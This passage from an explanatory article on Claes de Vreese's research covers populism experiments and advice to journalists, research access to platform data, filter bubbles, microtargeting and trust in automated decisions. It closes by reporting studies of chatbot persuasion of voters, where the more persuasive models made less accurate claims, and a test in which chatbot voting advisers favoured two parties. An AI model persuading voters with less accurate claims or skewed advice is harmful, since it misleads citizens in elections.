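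De Vreese's research has since moved towards other subjects. *Recent Publications*, the list kept by his Amsterdam centre, contains no new experiment by him on populist messages for 2025 or 2026. The closest is a 2026 article with Katjana Gattermann and E. van den Hoogen on how the performance of far-right parties affects voters' concerns about disinformation. His former co-author Hameleers has continued the work on blame. In *We can’t trust them!* (2026), he showed populist messages blaming politicians or the media to 428 people, to test whether the messages led people to regard facts as a matter of opinion. They had no such effect overall, but attacks on the media had the most influence on people who already distrusted it.

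### What journalists can do

News organisations can spread populism in two ways. De Vreese and colleagues call it populism *through* the media when a news report carries a politician's message, and populism *by* the media when a newsroom itself takes the people's side against the powerful. The second can grow out of the respectable view that journalists should hold the powerful to account. The articles in the Dutch experiment are an example of the second, because they featured no politician and the newspaper itself blamed the job losses on the failing policy of the EU or the government.

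Journalists can challenge populist claims, and de Vreese's Harvard paper offers them ten guidelines. He does not want them to silence populists, who may raise neglected issues or draw in people who had stayed out of politics. But populists may also threaten minority rights, the courts and the press.

De Vreese's first two guidelines, "Cover politics as usual" and "Don't cover politics as usual", are worded as opposites. In support of the first, he cites the Belgian party Vlaams Blok. Its opponents and the media neglected it, and it gained popularity as criticism of the established parties and media grew. In support of the second, he argues that balanced coverage can make a minority view look more popular than it is, and that some ideas go beyond what a liberal democracy can accept. The two guidelines are compatible if journalists treat populist politicians like any others but do not treat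 every idea as equally reasonable. However, de Vreese gives journalists no test for deciding which ideas go too far.

Most of the other guidelines are more practical. They advise journalists to be as wary of a politician's tweets as of a press release, and to ask for details. If a politician claimed that the government was giving Danes' money to immigrants, a reporter would ask how much money, under which law, and what the politician would do instead. Corrections should be matter-of-fact, because extra remarks about how persistent a falsehood is make them less effective. Reporters should also avoid covering a government as if it were still campaigning, since such strategic news can increase distrust.

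When a politician calls the press an enemy, De Vreese advises journalists against fighting back and suggests they explain why a free press is necessary. He also wants news organisations to be open about matters such as their ownership. In a talk reported in the Holberg Prize's *Committee Meeting and Consulate General Event Held in Amsterdam* (2018), he said that a profession under attack must earn its legitimacy, and that showing how it produces its coverage would help.

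*Shaping the electoral success of populism* (2018), a Democratic Audit post based on another paper by Hameleers, Bos and de Vreese, also recommends showing that several parties share responsibility for a problem, without ridiculing people who feel they have lost out. De Vreese based his guidelines on existing research, but his two experiments did not test them. A useful follow-up would add a government reply, or a question about the figures, to some of the articles and test whether readers still accept the accusation.

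Populists may attack scientists as well as politicians and journalists. In 2020 de Vreese told Ammodo that one hallmark of populism is questioning the authority of institutions, including the courts and science. He warned against concluding that the public had lost its trust in science, saying that trust was still considerable in Europe and the United States. He was more worried about politicians who use only the research that suits them, which he said "undermines democracy".

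## The turn to data, algorithms and AI

Linkage analysis works poorly on social media because each user gets a different feed. If Anna and Bram, the two invented newspaper readers, used the same platform, she might follow a Brussels correspondent and he might follow a group that wants to leave the EU. They might see none of the same stories, so a researcher could not give the platform a single score for how favourable it is to the EU.

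### Finding out what people see

In 2025, de Vreese told the Carlsberg Foundation that "it is a tragedy how poor the data are" in research on how people use AI and social media. His teams collect what they can through data donations and mock platforms, and he hopes technology companies will eventually have to supply the rest.

Data donation relies on European privacy law, which lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. They can then pass the file to researchers. The file may go back years and does not depend on anyone's memory. But it contains only what the company recorded and handed over, so it might list the posts a person liked and leave out the hundreds they scrolled past. Donors also may not be typical of users, since many people will not take the trouble or do not want strangers to see their data.

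Researchers can also ask volunteers to install software that records the websites they visit, including visits they forget or would rather not mention. However, a web address does not show what appeared on a personalised page, and software on a computer misses what its owner reads in phone apps.

A mock platform looks like social media, but the researcher controls the feed. Half the participants, chosen at random, might get more posts hostile to the EU than the other half. As in de Vreese's experiments with news articles, the evidence of cause is good but the setting is artificial, because people usually use the mock platform briefly and without their friends.

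The EU's Digital Services Act offers a fourth way. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying serious risks to society, including risks to elections. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The procedure for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025, a month after de Vreese expressed his hope to the Carlsberg Foundation.

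Platform records could show which posts reached which users, for far more people than any group of volunteers could cover. They would not show what those users thought, so researchers would still need surveys and people's permission to link their answers to the records. The companies also prepare the data themselves and can ask the regulator to change a request, for example to protect trade secrets. Even so, without these records researchers often have to rely on studies that the companies choose to run and publish.

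### From personalised news to AlgoSoc

De Vreese turned to this subject well before ChatGPT. In October 2026 he told Vețeleanu that he had worked for exactly a decade with Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, and that the collaboration had greatly influenced the research of both. In 2017 he told the Holberg Prize about a joint project with information lawyers and computer scientists to study how personalised media affect democratic debate and citizens' knowledge.

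De Vreese was Faculty Professor of Artificial Intelligence, Data and Democracy by February 2020, according to Ammodo. He took up his present chair in 2021, when the University of Amsterdam was creating several professorships in AI. That same year, he began directing the Digital Democracy Centre in Denmark.

Two Dutch programmes started in 2022 with funding from the research council NWO. According to the Center for Politics and Communication, the AI, Media and Democracy Lab studies how AI affects the media's role in democracy. It is one of NWO's laboratories for the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. It works with organisations including the publisher DPG Media, the Dutch interior ministry and BENEDMO, a Dutch and Flemish network against disinformation.

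AlgoSoc, a ten-year programme that runs until 2032, studies automated decision-making (decisions software makes with little or no human involvement) in justice, health and the media. Its researchers ask how society can protect public values such as fairness when software supports or replaces a judge, doctor or editor, and they aim to develop rules and institutions to govern such systems. De Vreese expects the programme's main effect to come from training a new generation of researchers, which its length makes possible.

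ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. De Vreese told Vețeleanu that generative AI "forced a complete pivot", because the proposals he and his colleagues had written years earlier were mostly about algorithms and automated decisions. One team was already studying AI in journalism and had to change its plans. He said the underlying questions stayed the same: how to protect public values, how to support the media's democratic function, and how to keep the technology under control through regulation.

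The political questions may be the same, but generative AI makes measurement harder because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A news feed selects from existing articles, which researchers can at least code if they obtain them.

### Filter bubbles

De Vreese and Helberger co-wrote an early review of the evidence on personalised news with four colleagues. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling et al., 2016) examined the fear that personalisation traps people among opinions they already share. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for this.

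The review distinguishes two kinds of personalisation. In self-selected personalisation, people choose what they want to see, as Bram does when he follows the anti-EU group. In pre-selected personalisation, a company's algorithm chooses for them, often without their knowledge. If Bram pauses over two posts about Brussels waste, the algorithm might show him ten more the next day.

Many studies had examined which news people choose for themselves. People prefer news they agree with, and American studies had linked one-sided news habits to more extreme views. The effects were small, though, and people who used a lot of partisan news also used more mainstream news than average. Most Europeans still got their news from traditional sources, above all public television. The American results also came from a two-party system, while Dutch voters choose among more than ten parties.

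There was much less evidence on algorithms. One study had found that personalisation changed 11 per cent of Google searches, but it was unclear whether that was a lot. A study of Facebook suggested that users' own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did, but other researchers disputed its validity. No comprehensive academic study had yet examined the effects of pre-selected news.

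Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded that there was "no empirical evidence that warrants any strong worries about filter bubbles". They added that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source of information.

The research on self-selected news supports this conclusion better than the research on algorithms does. The authors call for more independent research, but they also write that there is no reason to worry about pre-selected news because the technology is still too poor. One of their reasons is that people click on only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of targeted advertisements. But they admit that people may simply distrust advertising. People who ignore advertisements can still read the posts in their feeds.

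Their second condition soon came closer to being met. In *Filter bubble* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns noted that social media were becoming more important as a main source of news. The 2016 review therefore fairly describes what researchers knew at the time, but it cannot show that today's feeds are harmless. De Vreese himself was a little more worried when he spoke to the Holberg Prize in 2017. He thought people might find algorithmic selection harder to accept than their own choices, because it could put them in a bubble "by accident".

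### Microtargeting

Political parties can use the same technology for microtargeting, which means using data about voters to send different political messages to small groups of them. De Vreese and seven co-authors, again led by Zuiderveen Borgesius, weighed its benefits and dangers in *Online Political Microtargeting* (2018).

A party that knows what voters care about can send them relevant messages, which may interest people who ignore the general campaign and perhaps persuade them to vote. The party also wastes less money on people who will never support it. But it needs personal data to do this, so voters lose privacy, and it may neglect groups it considers not worth targeting. Companies that sell the advertisements, such as Facebook, gain power over campaigns.

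The article also warns that a party could present itself to each voter as if it cared only about that voter's issue. It might promise farmers higher subsidies while promising city families that it will cut farm spending to pay for schools. On television, a rival or a journalist would point out the contradiction, but perhaps nobody will if each group sees only its own advertisement. This is a danger even if the advertisements are not especially persuasive, because voters need accurate information about a party even if most of them would have supported it anyway.

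### Trust in automated decisions

De Vreese also studied how people feel when software makes decisions about them. For *In AI we trust?* (2020), he, Theo Araujo, Helberger and other colleagues surveyed 958 people from a national Dutch sample. Participants read short scenarios in which either a human expert or AI made a decision in the media, health or justice, with either serious or minor consequences.

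When asked about society in general, people were concerned about the risks of automated decisions and had mixed opinions on whether these decisions were fair or useful. They were more favourable when judging particular decisions, and often rated AI as highly as a human expert or higher. As summarised in *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023), participants considered AI less risky than human experts when the decision had serious consequences, and saw no difference when the consequences were minor. Older people saw more risk.

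The team left out 28 per cent of the 2,874 responses to the scenarios because of a check built into the experiment, but including them made little difference to the results.

The same survey asked people whether a human or a computer would make the fairer decision, and why. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, sorted the answers as follows:

| Answer | People | Share of all 958 | Share of clear answers |
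|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairer | 362 | 38% | 54% |
| Humans are fairer | 223 | 23% | 33% |
| It depends | 57 | 6% | 9% |
| Both are equally fair or unfair | 18 | 2% | 3% |
| They should work together | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| Unclear or no answer | 289 | 30% | – |

Most of the respondents who gave a clear answer assumed AI was fairer, but nearly a third did not give one. The article's abstract therefore overstates the result by attributing this view to "most respondents".

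About a quarter of the answers mentioned emotions, but people disagreed about whether emotions help. Some trusted a computer because it has no feelings to distort its judgement. Others thought a judge needs compassion to recognise mitigating circumstances. Helberger and colleagues concluded that people may want human contact as well as a correct decision. They also noted that participants had just read a definition of automated decision-making that described computers making decisions "based on data". This may have encouraged people to think of a neutral calculation.

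All these decisions were hypothetical. Nobody in the survey lost a benefit or received a diagnosis, and it is easier to call an automated decision fair when it hasn't gone against you. The answers are also old. The first report on the survey, *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World*, came out in September 2018, four years before ChatGPT and before the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became a national crisis. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm to select people for checks.

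A larger survey, reported in *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023), has the same problem with its date. The team questioned 6,643 people in ten European countries in July 2019. De Vreese co-authored the paper, and his Europinions grant paid for the work. People who trusted political institutions were more positive about letting AI recommend news and moderate social media. People who trusted the media were more negative about AI in news, perhaps because they were content with journalists. People with extreme political views were more negative about AI than people in the centre, although the team had expected them to welcome it as a way around mainstream editors.

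These results suggest that people's opinions about AI partly reflect their opinions of whoever makes the decisions now. A Dutch citizen who thinks judges are biased may prefer a computer despite knowing little about the technology. If so, a scandal in the courts could raise support for automated sentencing even if the software had not improved.

The 2018 answers may no longer hold. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that attitudes to AI had shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived, but had changed little in recent years. Both of de Vreese's surveys predate that shift. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that helps a human expert and to be more sceptical when it replaces human judgement. The Dutch question about fairness asked people to compare a human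 with a computer, and only nine of them suggested that the two should work together.

AlgoSoc's AI Opinion Monitor, a panel survey, should give a better picture of change. AlgoSoc lists five rounds between March 2024 and May 2026, each with about 4,000 people in the Netherlands. Respondents judge whether more automated decisions in the news media, the legal system and healthcare would be useful, risky or fairer.

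In the first round, 70 per cent of respondents had never used generative AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *70% of Dutch people don't use generative AI* (2024), but 74 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 had used it in the past year. About half of all respondents said they regularly saw AI-generated content online, yet they rated their ability to recognise it at 2.58 out of 7. Their reports of how often they see such content are therefore weak evidence of how much there is.

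People may not realise when a decision is automated. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports on research by the Dutch data protection authority. In that research, 39 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible when several large companies had repeatedly rejected an applicant. People given de Vreese's scenarios knew whether a human or a computer had made the decision, but real applicants often do not, so they cannot easily object to the computer's part in it.

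### Big tech and political pressure

De Vreese wants more democratic control over technology companies. In October 2026 he gave a public lecture in Amsterdam titled "What if we regain control over big tech?". The University of Amsterdam's *Alumni Week* (2026) announced that the lecture would cover how AI is "creeping" into democratic processes and institutions, and the choices needed now to protect democratic values.

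A year earlier he had warned the Carlsberg Foundation that sweeping statements about big tech and persuasion often hide "a much more nuanced and detailed picture". The two positions are compatible, because a company that decides what millions of people see has power that a democracy may want to limit, whether or not it has changed many votes. Similarly, the 2016 review found little evidence of filter bubbles but still called for openness about how algorithms select the news, partly because nobody could settle the debate without it.

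De Vreese told the Carlsberg Foundation that ideologically driven resistance to research on disinformation was growing, and that he was especially worried about campaigns against women and early-career scholars. Such campaigns can affect what the public learns about technology companies, because a young researcher on a temporary contract may choose a safer subject. People could then mistake the lack of studies for evidence that there is no harm.

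### Can chatbots persuade voters?

De Vreese's teams study how campaigns use AI and how it contributes to misinformation. His caution about persuasion rests largely on decades of research into news and advertising. Unlike a news story or an advertisement, a chatbot can ask a voter why she disagrees and answer her objections one by one.

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested what difference this makes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These effects are larger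 than those usually found for video advertisements.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

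Conversations with chatbots therefore have larger effects than the small ones De Vreese expected. His broader warning against sweeping claims holds up better. Personalisation had only a weak effect, which contradicts the popular idea that a campaign can control voters once it knows enough about them. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for a study. In a real campaign, many people would close the chat, and those who stayed might hear from the opposing campaign the next day.

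Chatbots may also influence voters who ask them for advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers and found that they recommended the same two parties far too often, whatever the user's views. No campaign had to pay for these recommendations or persuade voters to seek them. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers would need to know how many voters ask for such advice, what answers they get and whether they follow the advice. The chatbot companies hold most of the records on the first two.
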